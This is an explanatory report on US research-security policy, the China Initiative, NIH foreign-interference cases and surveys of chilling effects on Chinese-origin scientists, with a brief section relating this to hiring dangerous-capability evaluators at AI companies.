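# Chilling effects on Chinese-origin scientists: US research security and hiring for AI safety work

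## Background: research security, the China Initiative and chilling effects

Since 2018 the United States government has tried harder to stop China from acquiring American research and technology by improper means. It has prosecuted scientists, questioned universities about their staff and tightened the rules on what researchers must disclose. Many of the scientists under scrutiny were Chinese-origin, meaning born in China or of Chinese descent, whatever their citizenship. Researchers have asked whether the campaign frightened other Chinese-origin scientists into leaving the country or giving up lawful work. The same question now applies to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), which face pressure to limit what their foreign staff may see.

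Research security usually refers to rules and investigations that aim to stop foreign governments from improperly obtaining or steering research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), Americans have debated whether rivals exploit the openness of US science since at least the 1940s, and in the early 1980s the debate was about the Soviet Union. President Reagan issued a directive in 1985 that still largely governs policy. It says that the results of federally funded fundamental research (basic and applied work of the kind scientists normally publish) should be widely available, and that the government should classify work that must be kept secret for security reasons.

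A laboratory that publishes its results often has little to steal, apart from unpublished data and confidential grant proposals. Research-security rules therefore mostly concern who else pays a researcher, which foreign posts the researcher holds, and whether the grant application disclosed them. The typical offence under these rules is leaving something off a form rather than taking a secret, as a spy would.

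### The China Initiative

The China Initiative was a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and related offences linked to China. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced it on 1 November 2018, and his speech, *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* (2018), was mostly about commercial theft. The same day, he announced an indictment of a Chinese state-owned company, a Taiwanese company and three individuals over an alleged scheme to steal memory-chip secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, an Idaho manufacturer. He mentioned research labs and universities only late in the speech, as newer targets of Chinese espionage, and did not mention talent programmes.

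One of the Initiative's goals, according to the Department of Justice (2020), was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China co-opts into transferring technology. Prosecutors were particularly interested in the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government scheme that recruits senior scientists working abroad, sometimes for a part-time post that they hold alongside their American job. The department said such schemes rewarded theft. Joining one was not in itself a crime, but lying about it to a federal funder was.

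Both parties were concerned about these schemes. In the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Carper, Portman Bipartisan Report Reveals Lack of Federal Response* (2019), a Republican and a Democrat jointly complained that American taxpayers had unwittingly funded China's economic and military rise while federal agencies did little. The subcommittee also found that the Chinese government began deleting online references to Thousand Talents in October 2018 and told recruiters to keep the name out of written notices. This is good evidence of concealment but weaker evidence of theft, because American scrutiny had by then given China a reason to hide its recruits' names whatever they were doing.

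The department emphasised that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade-secret theft cases had some link to China. The Department of Justice (2021) repeated both figures unchanged sixteen months later. They probably reflect a real difference between China and other states, although prosecutors will also find more cases linked to China if they look hardest there. The figures don't show how common theft is among Chinese-origin scientists, which an employer would want to know before screening people by origin.

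### The NIH inquiries

A second campaign ran alongside the prosecutions and reached more academics. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, began it more than two months before Sessions spoke. In a letter of 20 August 2018 to the institutions it funds, NIH (2018) listed three concerns: the diversion of intellectual property to other countries, peer reviewers who leaked confidential grant applications, and researchers who failed to disclose substantial foreign support. The director, Francis Collins, warned institutions to expect questions about specific personnel and encouraged them to arrange an FBI briefing.

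NIH inquiries often began with staff checking a scientist's grant documents against their published papers for discrepancies, such as a Chinese affiliation that appeared in only one of them. Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, count 273 cases in which NIH contacted an institution. About half began with the agency's own staff, 31% with self-disclosures and 19% with the FBI.

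*Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, 2023) reports that NIH then emailed the scientists' universities, asking them to investigate their own faculty, and that the universities treated the matter as a confidential personnel question. NIH defended the secrecy as a way to protect the scientists' privacy. No judge heard the evidence, but in about 45% of the cases the scientist resigned or lost the job. This secrecy may well spread fear further than a trial would, because colleagues see someone disappear from the department without learning why.

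NIH maintains that it "was not involved in the China Initiative" and that it looks at actions and not countries, according to Report on Research Compliance's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024). It is fair to say that NIH did not run the Initiative, but the FBI referred a fifth of the agency's cases, and China was the country of concern in nearly nine out of ten. The agency also stresses that such cases are rare, and NIH (2024) linked fewer than 1% of its roughly 40,000 lead scientists to foreign-interference concerns. The share among Chinese-origin scientists must be higher, because the 40,000 includes scientists of all origins, but NIH gives no figure for it.

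### The end of the name

Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that civil rights groups had told him the programme fuelled bias, and that scientists had told him prosecutions over grant paperwork created "a chilling atmosphere". He concluded that the Initiative was "not the right approach" and replaced it with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

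Olsen did not concede the charge of bias. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions, and that its mistake was to group cases under one country's name, which created a "harmful perception" of unequal treatment. He offered no figures to show whether that perception was correct.

Some practices changed along with the name. Olsen's division took over supervision of academic cases and promised to weigh whether the researcher meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered and whether national or economic security was at stake. Researchers who voluntarily corrected old disclosures would have a better chance of avoiding prosecution. But the cases already in court continued, and Olsen told reporters that the department stood behind them (WFDD, 2022). Senator Chuck Grassley objected within the week, repeating the 80% figure and calling the Initiative a strategic prioritisation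 of threats from the Chinese Communist Party (Grassley, 2022).

The China Initiative is still disputed. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package whose accompanying report told the department to restore the programme's policies, but lawmakers removed that language before final passage, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. By June 2026 the defence lawyer Robert Fisher was speaking of a "China Initiative 2.0". Seth's *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (2026) reports that Fisher told a panel he saw a large rise in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. His account is weak evidence of scale, because the people a defence lawyer meets are those who need one. But an investigation that ends without charges leaves no court record, so for now outsiders have to rely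 in large part on accounts like his.

### What a chilling effect is

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity, or leave, because they fear suspicion or punishment. The phrase comes from American free-speech law, where judges worried that vague statutes would silence people whom no court would convict. For example, after a biologist loses a job following an NIH letter, a colleague who has broken no rule might drop a co-author in Shanghai, let a grant deadline pass or take a post in Singapore. The colleague's response is the chilling effect, as distinct from the direct effect on the biologist.

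Chilling effects are hard to measure because they consist largely of things people didn't do, such as applying for grants, and no database records these. Surveys can ask people directly, but those with a grievance are more likely to respond. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at US universities and warned that both of the biases they identified would exaggerate the China Initiative's harm.

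Xie and colleagues also cite a fall in applications to the National Science Foundation, another federal funder, of 17% overall and 28% among Asian American scientists between 2011 and 2020. The larger fall among Asian American scientists may reflect a chilling effect, but the period starts seven years before the Initiative did, and the two totals do not show when the gap opened.

Choosing when a study should end is also difficult. Junming Huang, one of the survey's authors, said in Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* that attitudes took about a year to shift after the Initiative began and would take longer to recover. A study that stops too early will miss part of the effect, while one that continues into 2020 will also capture the effects of the pandemic, closed borders and a rise in anti-Asian hostility.

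A drop in US–China co-authorship cannot by itself show that the policy did harm or that it worked, a limitation that advocates on either side tend to overlook. A count of joint papers does not distinguish between a researcher who quits a secret paid post in Wuhan and one who abandons an open, properly disclosed collaboration there. The policy was meant to stop the first kind of tie, and the loss of the second is the chilling effect. The better studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among exposed scientists with the change among similar scientists who were less exposed. This method accounts for causes common to both groups, but it still cannot distinguish lawful ties from improper ones.

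### Four groups that people run together

Public argument about "Chinese scientists" mixes people in very different legal positions.

Chinese nationals on temporary visas usually depend on a job or course of study for their right to stay in the United States. US export law treats them as foreign persons, so showing them controlled technology inside the country can count as an export to China (a "deemed export"). Some of the China Initiative's more serious allegations concerned visa holders. For example, prosecutors charged Yanqing Ye, a visiting student at Boston University, with hiding her rank as a lieutenant in the Chinese army.

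Permanent residents (green card holders) from China are generally still Chinese nationals, but US export law treats them like American citizens. An employer that screens by citizenship will therefore exclude them even though the export rules do not require it.

Restrictions on foreign persons do not apply to naturalised citizens, but citizenship can do little to protect them if they are prosecuted. Qing Wang came from China in 1986 and became a US citizen in 2005. Federal agents arrested him in May 2020 over grants for his research at the Cleveland Clinic, which fired him the same day. The charges were dismissed fourteen months later. His lawyer told Report on Research Compliance that by then no American institution would employ him, and he went back to China.

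Most US-born people of Chinese descent have never been citizens of another country. They appear in the statistics mainly because many studies identify Chinese-origin scientists by surname, which does not indicate birthplace or citizenship.

The same person often holds the first three statuses in turn. Xie and colleagues estimate that students from China on temporary visas earned 17% of all American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and that about 87% of such graduates have stayed in the country. A rule aimed at visa holders therefore affects many future citizens. But findings about one group do not always apply to another. A tenured professor with a US passport can stay and complain at less risk, while an engineer on a work visa has more to lose from attracting attention and fewer ties to the country.

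### Dangerous-capability evaluation

The problem is especially acute for the small occupation of dangerous-capability evaluators, who test whether an AI model can help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. They might ask the model what an attacker would ask and have biologists grade the answers, compare how far novices get with and without its help, or test what it can break into by itself on a practice network. A company wants the results before release, while it can still add safeguards or hold the model back, so evaluators work on unreleased models. They often need a version without the usual refusals, because a refusal shows that a safeguard worked but not whether the model has the dangerous knowledge. If it does, its answers may be usable by a weapon-maker. Evaluators therefore handle both unreleased models and hazardous information,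 which makes them obvious candidates for screening. They are also hard to replace, because the work requires an understanding of both machine learning and a field such as virology or network intrusion.

### Qian Xuesen, and the question

Both sides of the argument cite Qian Xuesen. Qian came from China to the United States to study in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. The next year the government revoked his security clearance over alleged Communist ties. When he tried to leave for China, the government detained him and then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, after talks in which the US sought the return of American prisoners from China, and went on to lead China's missile programme.

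Critics of research security see Qian's case as one in which the US handed a rival a rocket scientist out of misplaced suspicion. Others see it as evidence that one person can take knowledge of a strategic technology to China. The case does prove that driving out a single expert can do a country serious harm, but it can't show how often that happens. China, which had Soviet help with missiles in the 1950s, might also have built them without him. The case isn't really an example of a chilling effect either, because the government acted against Qian directly, and nobody was measuring how his departure affected the Chinese-origin colleagues who stayed.

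Qian's story involves both a loss and a danger, and any judgement on screening needs an estimate of the talent it drives away and the harm it prevents. The loss depends on how many people leave, stay away or avoid sensitive work, and how hard they are to replace. Kai Li, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Physics World that losing talent to other countries is itself a national security problem. On the danger, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, and that foreign spies were targeting AI companies (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). If they are right, the threat is real and growing, but it is much harder to establish how much of it an employer would stop by sorting staff according to nationality.

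## Investigations and prosecutions: what the records show

The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the China Initiative, so the number of cases depends on who counts them. The best count is a database of 77 cases published by the magazine MIT Technology Review in December 2021. *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (Kuo, 2021) records how two of the magazine's reporters, Eileen Guo and Jess Aloe, built it. They started with the press releases on the department's China Initiative web page and checked them against the federal courts' online records. They then added cases that the department had acknowledged as part of the Initiative but had left off the page or taken down. The method's great strength is that the department could hardly disown cases it had labelled itself. But the reporters knew the list was incomplete, and a list that starts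 from press releases will favour cases that prosecutors wanted the public to hear about.

The database covers 148 individuals, 130 of whom (88%) were of Chinese heritage, as well as some institutions. Prosecutors had charged all of these people, and most were not academics, so the figure of about 150 is wrong when it is cited, as it sometimes is, as the number of academics the Initiative investigated. Those charged included hackers in China and a man who had financed a turtle-smuggling ring from New York to Hong Kong. Guo gave the number of academics as 23. The reporters found that the programme had drifted from commercial espionage towards academics, whose cases were mostly about undisclosed funding and affiliations. Some academics whom the FBI first suspected of passing information to China later pleaded guilty to false statements or tax fraud.

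By December 2021 courts had convicted only about a quarter of the people and institutions charged. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that opposed the Initiative, says a third of the cases had ended in conviction. Both figures may well be right, because an indictment of several hackers in China adds several unconvicted defendants but only one case. Kuo contrasted the low rate with the roughly 90% that federal prosecutors usually achieve in white-collar cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the department, because the low rate includes defendants who were still waiting for trial and the hackers charged with the Equifax data breach, whom nobody expected to appear in court. American courts very rarely try people in their absence. Leaving out both groups would give a fairer and higher rate.

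After the reporters asked the department for comment, it removed 17 cases with 39 defendants from its list and added two cases with five defendants. It called this standard practice. One of the removed cases had ended in an acquittal, so the revised list made the programme look more successful than it was.

### Four professors

Under the federal false-statement law, prosecutors must prove that a person knowingly and wilfully made a false statement, that it concerned a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, and that it was material. A statement is material if it could influence a decision the agency has to make. This requirement distinguishes lying to a funder from filling in an employer's form dishonestly.

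In December 2021, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese origin, on all the charges against him, which covered false statements and tax offences. He had joined the Thousand Talents Plan through a university in Wuhan and denied it when federal investigators asked.

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the Initiative. According to the Asian American Scholar Forum (2024), an advocacy group, the FBI first visited him in 2018 and prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements in early 2020. The jury deadlocked in June 2021. Prosecutors wanted to retry Hu, but the judge acquitted him first, ruling that they had not shown that he intended to defraud NASA, his funder. The trial also embarrassed the FBI. Guo told Kuo that the agent on the case had lied many times, and that department officials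 had described the agent to her as one bad apple.

Gang Chen, a Chinese-born American citizen, had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 2001. Prosecutors accused him of leaving connections with Chinese institutions off his grant applications, then dropped the case after about a year for lack of evidence, according to AAJA Voices' *It won’t take long until it’s my turn*. Chen said the shock had taken a big toll on his wife and children. The Wire China reported that his arrest caused outrage across MIT almost immediately, unlike Lieber's at Harvard.

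The case of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, lasted longest and left the most detailed record. It began with a quarrel over authorship. *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (Moritz, 2024), the federal appeals court's opinion, recounts that a visiting scholar demanded $300,000 from Tao and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy" if he refused. When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip, and later impersonated other people to make further accusations. The FBI opened an espionage investigation but found no espionage.

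It did find that Tao had been negotiating a full-time professorship at Fuzhou University under a Chinese talent programme. He asked a Kansas colleague how to split a job between two universities, pretending the other was in Germany. He obtained a semester free of teaching, supposedly to concentrate on research, and spent most of the months before his arrest in China. In September 2018 he left the disclosure section of the university's annual form blank.

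Prosecutors charged Tao with seven counts of wire fraud and three of false statements, and dropped two of the ten before the trial in March 2022. The jury convicted him on four counts and acquitted him on the other four. The trial judge then threw out three of the convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Tao meant to deprive the university or his funders of money or property. The remaining conviction was for making a false statement by leaving a section of the form blank.

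The appeals court reversed that conviction too, in July 2024, over one judge's dissent. It assumed that the statement was false but found no federal decision it could have influenced. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy had funded Tao's last proposals before he filled in the form, and the university never applied for more money on his behalf. On the majority's view, a scientist can deceive an employer about a Chinese post without committing a federal crime. The dissenting judge would have upheld the conviction because a funder would generally want to know about such a post.

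By then Tao had no job. The University of Kansas had fired him in 2023, while the last conviction still stood, and it has refused to rehire him, according to Northwest Asian Weekly's *University of Kansas refuses to hire back AAPI professor wrongfully accused* (2025). Tao sued, and a federal judge let his discrimination claims proceed in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kansas Professor Advances Claims Over ‘China Initiative’ Ouster* (2026). The ruling means only that he had adequately stated his claims. In July he sued again, alleging retaliation. Lawrence Journal-World's *Former professor sues KU after university accused him of Chinese espionage* reports that he objects to a review board made up of untenured staff, whose careers depend on the university. In April, seven years after losing his laboratory, he accepted an untenured post in Arizona.

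These cases don't reliably show whether the Initiative targeted conduct or ancestry, though defenders cite Lieber as proof of the former and critics cite the other three as proof of the latter. Lieber lied directly to investigators, while Tao's form stayed in a university office. Such differences in evidence could explain the different verdicts whether or not prosecutors were fair.

Andrew Lelling, the Massachusetts prosecutor whose office charged both Lieber and Chen, said while in office that the Initiative's chilling effect was a good thing because it made scientists careful about disclosure. Guo said that he counted research cases as successes even when they ended in a plea to a lesser offence. He later concluded that the Initiative had gone too far and that the message had been sent. His comments suggest that at least one senior official wanted some fear among scientists who had done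 nothing illegal, which is relevant to the surveys and departure figures.

### Losing a post without a charge

Far more scientists lost their jobs than were convicted of a crime. Valdez and colleagues report that NIH received allegations about 721 scientists between 2017 and June 2026. NIH took up 273 of these cases with an institution, and 122 of the scientists involved resigned or were dismissed. Three were convicted: Lieber, Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University and Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State.

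NIH writes to the employer because universities and hospitals, not individual scientists, hold its grants. The employer then compares what the scientist declared with what NIH has found. A breach of the employer's own disclosure policy may be enough for it to act, without proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt or evidence that the omission could have influenced a grant. The employer also has money at stake. The government has recovered or agreed repayments of $39.6 million in 55 cases, and the Justice Department played no part in the final resolution of 49 of them. A university that may have to repay one grant and hopes to win another has little reason to fight for the scientist.

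An earlier tally, NIH's *Foreign Interference Summary*, counted resignations and early retirements as well as terminations. Another 57 scientists in the tally kept their jobs but lost access to NIH grants, which for a biomedical researcher can mean losing the laboratory. Lu Wuyuan, a protein chemist, retired from the University of Maryland after more than two decades when NIH began asking about his Chinese affiliations, and moved to Fudan University in Shanghai. Lu told McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, in *In the race to attract the world’s smartest minds, China is gaining*, that he went voluntarily and that his work in China had not conflicted with his federal funding. In the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021), a defence lawyer who had counselled as many as ten targeted researchers called the whole thing "a shakedown" and said that almost all of them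 had been fired or pressed to leave.

NIH found at least one serious violation, such as an undisclosed grant, talent award or patent, in 86% of the 273 cases, and cleared only ten scientists completely. This is a serious reply to the charge that it ruined people over nothing. If the findings are right, most of these scientists did hide something their funder was entitled to know. But all the listed violations are failures to disclose, not theft. The 86% is also a rate among people NIH had already picked out, so it doesn't measure how common such lapses are among scientists in general.

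About 35% of the scientists in cases that NIH staff discovered lost their jobs, compared with 54% in cases that came from self-disclosure. This is surprising, because one would expect candour to count in a scientist's favour. A single institution, the Moffitt Cancer Center, supplied a fifth of the self-disclosed cases, which may explain part of the gap. Institutions may also tend to report the cases on which they have already decided to act. Still, a scientist who saw these figures would not feel encouraged to come forward.

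### Is it profiling?

The strongest evidence for profiling is how the cases began. Carol Lam, a former US attorney, spoke of "perverse incentives". The Brennan Center explains that a programme that has to show results on China will look for people with Chinese connections and then for something to charge them with. The Tao investigation fits this description, since investigators turned to how he had filled in forms after the espionage allegation collapsed. So do the visa cases against five Chinese researchers whom the department had accused of hiding military ties. It dropped the charges in 2021, after the FBI's own analysts warned that belonging to the Chinese army's civilian service was an unreliable sign of deceit and an even less reliable sign of technology transfer.

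The department responds that the threat is real and comes from Beijing. Olsen, announcing the end of the Initiative, pointed to four recent espionage prosecutions involving China and to agents caught stealing semiconductor technology and seeds. Juries have convicted defendants in some of the most serious cases, including Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer found guilty in November 2021 of plotting to steal aviation secrets from American companies. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), published by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that economic espionage was a significant part of the Thousand Talents Plan and says China has tried to bring scientists home since 1950. If China recruits mainly among scientists of Chinese origin, even a fair investigation of its recruits will find mainly scientists of Chinese origin.

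Neither the 88% nor the conviction rate can show on its own whether there was bias. Suppose a university employs 100 scientists of Chinese origin and 100 others, and ten in each group are hiding a foreign salary. If investigators check only the first group, they will find ten offenders, and prosecutors may convict all ten. The conviction rate would then be 100%, even though the selection was wholly discriminatory. Conversely, prosecutors who bring weak cases against everyone alike will lose most of them without any bias.

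Two comparisons would tell us more. The first would look at scientists with the same kind of undisclosed foreign post, whether in China or in Germany, to see if those of Chinese origin were more likely to be investigated. The second would look at how often prosecutions end in dismissal or acquittal. Olsen denied that the department applied "a lower standard" to cases connected with China. If prosecutors do charge Chinese-origin defendants on weaker evidence, a larger share of those cases should fail than of comparable cases against other people. Biased juries would hide this difference, and so would frightened defendants who plead guilty to weak charges.

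Nobody has made either comparison for the academic cases. There are too few of them, and hardly any of the well-known defendants are like Lieber. The department's 2022 review, whose purpose Olsen described as "forward-looking", assessed whether the programme still served the department's needs and did not audit past decisions. NIH may be better placed to make the comparisons. About three-quarters of the scientists in its 273 cases gave their race as Asian and a fifth as white, but its published tables don't break down outcomes by race, so they can't show whether a white scientist with the same undisclosed grant was more likely to keep the job. NIH also collects no data on citizenship or national origin.

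The closest thing to a proper test is Andrew Kim's analysis of all prosecutions from 1996 to 2020 under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. MIT Technology Review covered the study under the heading "Strong evidence of charges with less evidence". Two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, Gorski and Toomey (2021), welcomed it as showing bias against people of Asian heritage, but pointed out that it leaves out the many defendants charged under other laws. Hu, Chen and Tao are among those defendants.

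Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, criticizes Kim's methods and concludes that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable in China-related theft. This distinction is useful and may be correct for trade secrets, but it gives the department less support in the professors' cases, since Chen was an American citizen. A study of prosecuted thefts also reflects investigators' choices about where to look, and counts of known spying have a similar limitation. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that 45% of the identifiable actors were Chinese military or government employees, 30% were private Chinese citizens and 33% were non-Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Those categories overlap and don't separate Americans of Chinese descent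 from other Americans, so they can't serve as a benchmark for the 88%.

On the available evidence, the Initiative clearly fell most heavily on people of Chinese origin, and in several cases investigators remained suspicious long after the facts had stopped supporting it. It remains unproven whether officials would have treated scientists of another origin differently in the same circumstances, though the department has done little to show that they would not. Most of the relevant decisions are also not public. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes the then FBI director as saying in January 2022 that more than 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, with a new case about every 12 hours. That pace would mean about 730 new cases a year, compared with 77 in the database for the Initiative's first three years. Many will have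 concerned hackers, companies or diplomats, and counterintelligence work often has aims other than a trial. Still, court records give scientists little indication of how likely the FBI is to investigate them.

### The record since 2025

The attempt in Congress to bring back the Initiative ended in January 2026. Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026), an article for the Asian American news site NextShark, reports that Representative Tom Cole had defended the attempt. Opponents included 82 civil rights organisations and more than 1,000 university researchers, who said in a letter that the original programme had served China's recruitment goals better than any talent plan. In its summary of the next year's bill, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the House Appropriations Committee again promises to invest in efforts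 to counter Communist China.

Without waiting for Congress, prosecutors brought a series of cases at the University of Michigan in 2025 over undeclared biological material. The first, in June, accused two Chinese researchers of smuggling a crop fungus, and Gioia (2025) followed it for a campus paper in *What Ever Happened to the Michigan Fungus Smugglers?* The Blaze's *Chinese researcher dies at scandal-ridden University of Michigan* counts at least six researchers charged that year, while World Socialist Web Site's *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide of University of Michigan* (2026) counts five. The counts probably differ because one of the two people in the fungus case worked at a university in China, not because the outlets are at opposite ends of American politics. The local US attorney, Jerome Gorgon, called the cases part of "a long and alarming pattern" of crime by Chinese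 nationals under the university's cover.

In May 2026 investigators accused Chuan Wang, a former University of Michigan researcher, of claiming modest jobs on his visa applications while being publicly known in China for his work on military drones (Terrill, 2026, *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties*). This allegation is closer to the Initiative's original concerns.

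Youhuang Xiang was a research scholar in biology at Indiana University. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports that federal agents arrested him at a Chicago airport in November 2025. They accused him of smuggling E. coli samples and of concealing his membership of the Chinese Communist Party. He spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty to smuggling in April 2026 and was then deported.

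These cases differ from the professors' cases. The Indiana and fungus cases involve physical material carried past customs, which is easier to prove than intent to deceive a funder. The defendants are also mostly junior and on temporary visas, without tenured jobs to defend. Defendants who can leave detention and go home by pleading guilty have good reason to do so even if the evidence is thin. A run of guilty pleas may therefore make the newer cases look stronger than the older ones even though no jury has weighed the evidence.

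Another Michigan researcher, Danhao Wang, a Chinese national who worked on semiconductors in the engineering college, died in March 2026. CBS News' *Investigation underway after Chinese researcher at University of Michigan found dead* reports that he fell inside a campus building on 19 March, shortly after speaking with federal investigators. Chinese officials alleged "hostile questioning", and the Justice Department did not respond when Dailey asked whether Wang had been investigated (*University of Michigan researcher’s death draws scrutiny, diplomatic tension with China*, 2026).

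In September, the Detroit Free Press obtained the campus police report. According to *新进展！中国学者在美国坠楼疑云，一重要涉案方身份曝光* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (环球时报), the report states that two Homeland Security staff visited Wang at home on the morning of 18 March. They talked with him for about ten minutes there and half an hour in a café, after which he left alone. The local medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. The public record does not establish why he died or whether the interview was connected to his death.

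Most of the current activity seems to come before any charge. Seth reports that Robert Fisher, who had defended Gang Chen, spoke of a "China Initiative 2.0" when describing clients whose homes agents had searched or whom officers had stopped at the border. Fisher is a former federal prosecutor, so he should be able to recognize a serious investigation. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, said that the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which he considered less visible and more effective. If Zhu is right, a database of prosecutions like the one from 2021 would now miss much of what Chinese-origin scientists fear.

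## Surveys of Chinese-origin scientists

The court and NIH records cover only scientists whom investigators had already singled out. Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to find out how those scientists' colleagues reacted. Xie and colleagues surveyed the largest sample of Chinese-origin faculty, online, between December 2021 and March 2022. Lieber's conviction, the dismissal of the case against Gang Chen and the end of the China Initiative all fell within those months, but Xie and colleagues give one set of figures for the whole period, so their results can't show whether these events changed respondents' views.

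Xie and colleagues ran the survey on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that grew out of Chen's case. The Forum asked its 55 members to forward the invitation to Chinese American faculty. It also asked the presidents of 11 professional and alumni associations, such as the Association of Chinese Scholars in Computing, to send it to their members. The survey received 1,394 valid responses. The researchers then removed a few students, people who were not Chinese or had not stated their ethnicity, and 30 people who worked in industry or had not given a position. Of the remaining 1,304, nearly half were full professors, about three-quarters were men and 77% had held a federal grant.

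### What the respondents said

Newspapers most often quote the finding that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States. Another 65% figure covers those who worried about collaborating with China, while 42% were afraid to conduct research and 35% felt unwelcome. Sixty-one percent had thought of leaving the country, and 45% of those who had ever held a federal grant wanted to avoid applying for one. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. At least half of the respondents must therefore have both thought of leaving and wanted to contribute.

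Some of these figures suggest stronger answers than respondents gave. The 72% combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. On grants, the survey asked whether respondents had "considered avoiding applications for federal grants due to the current political climate". Considering this is weaker than wishing to do it, and much weaker than doing it, but the claim has become stronger with each retelling. *Reverse Brain Drain*, a policy brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, lists "45% avoiding federal grant applications" among its main points. Kim, in the blog post *Coming Home*, describes 45% of respondents as "actively avoiding" them and omits that the figure covers only people who had held a grant. Among all respondents, 34% had considered avoiding applications.

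The answers about leaving are also only partly about China. About 47% had considered moving to an Asian country and 46% to a country outside Asia, and roughly a third must have considered both. Many of those who left might go to Canada or Europe, in which case American science would lose them without China gaining them.

### Why they were afraid, and who was most afraid

Xie and colleagues offered respondents five possible reasons for feeling unsafe. The most common choices were US government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers (67%) and anti-Asian hate and violence (65%). Fewer people chose American officials' attacks on China (38%), retaliation by either government against family or collaborators (37%), or the risk that someone would report what they said (31%).

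Of the 445 people who intended to avoid grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and about two-thirds worried that their collaborations with China would put them under suspicion. The 84% figure is the survey's clearest evidence of a chilling effect, because these respondents mostly feared punishment for honest mistakes, which are not crimes. It also suggests that clear disclosure rules and a safe way to correct errors might remove much of the fear with little loss of security.

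Universities seem to have added to the fear. Among those who answered the question, 80% said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, and only 3.4% said it still did. Respondents were recalling the earlier period, but their memories would have to be very inaccurate to produce a drop that large.

Xie and colleagues used logistic regression to see who was most affected. This method estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an answer while holding the others constant. Their coefficients imply that the odds of being afraid to do research were about twice as high for engineers and computer scientists as for mathematicians and physical scientists, and the odds of having considered avoiding federal grants were about 1.6 times as high. Life scientists were also more fearful than mathematicians, which is unsurprising given the NIH inquiries. When the regression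 also included the measures of fear, most of the computer scientists' extra reluctance to apply for grants disappeared, so fear probably explains most of it.

But engineers and computer scientists were no more likely than mathematicians to have thought of leaving. The odds of having thought of leaving were about 1.7 times as high for assistant professors as for full professors, and were also higher for people who had held federal grants. Assistant professors were much less likely than full professors to consider avoiding grants. They probably need the money to get tenure, and they have less to give up by moving. A single measure of "the chilling effect" would hide this difference between senior people, who mostly thought about doing less, and junior people, who mostly thought about going elsewhere.

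### What a comparison group adds

Xie and colleagues surveyed only Chinese-origin faculty, so their 72% figure has no baseline. Many American academics felt anxious during the pandemic, and some professors in any group will have thought about moving abroad. The survey therefore can't show how much of the anxiety is specific to people of Chinese origin.

For *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, Lee and Li surveyed scientists of both Chinese and other descent. They worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, and surveyed faculty, postdocs and graduate students at 83 leading research universities between May and July 2021. They collected 75,762 names from university websites, then wrote to all 14,247 people with Chinese surnames and an equal number of the others, chosen at random. Because surnames can mislead, they grouped respondents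 by self-reported descent, which gave 658 scientists of Chinese descent and 782 of other descent.

About 51% of the Chinese-origin scientists felt considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was surveilling them, compared with 12% of the others. Among the Chinese-origin respondents, 40% of US citizens and 56% of non-citizens felt this fear. Among scientists who had recently done research involving China, 41% of the Chinese-origin group had limited their communication with collaborators there, compared with 13% of the rest. Of those who had ended a collaboration early, 51 of 65 Chinese-origin scientists said they wanted to distance themselves because of the China Initiative, compared with nine of 33 others.

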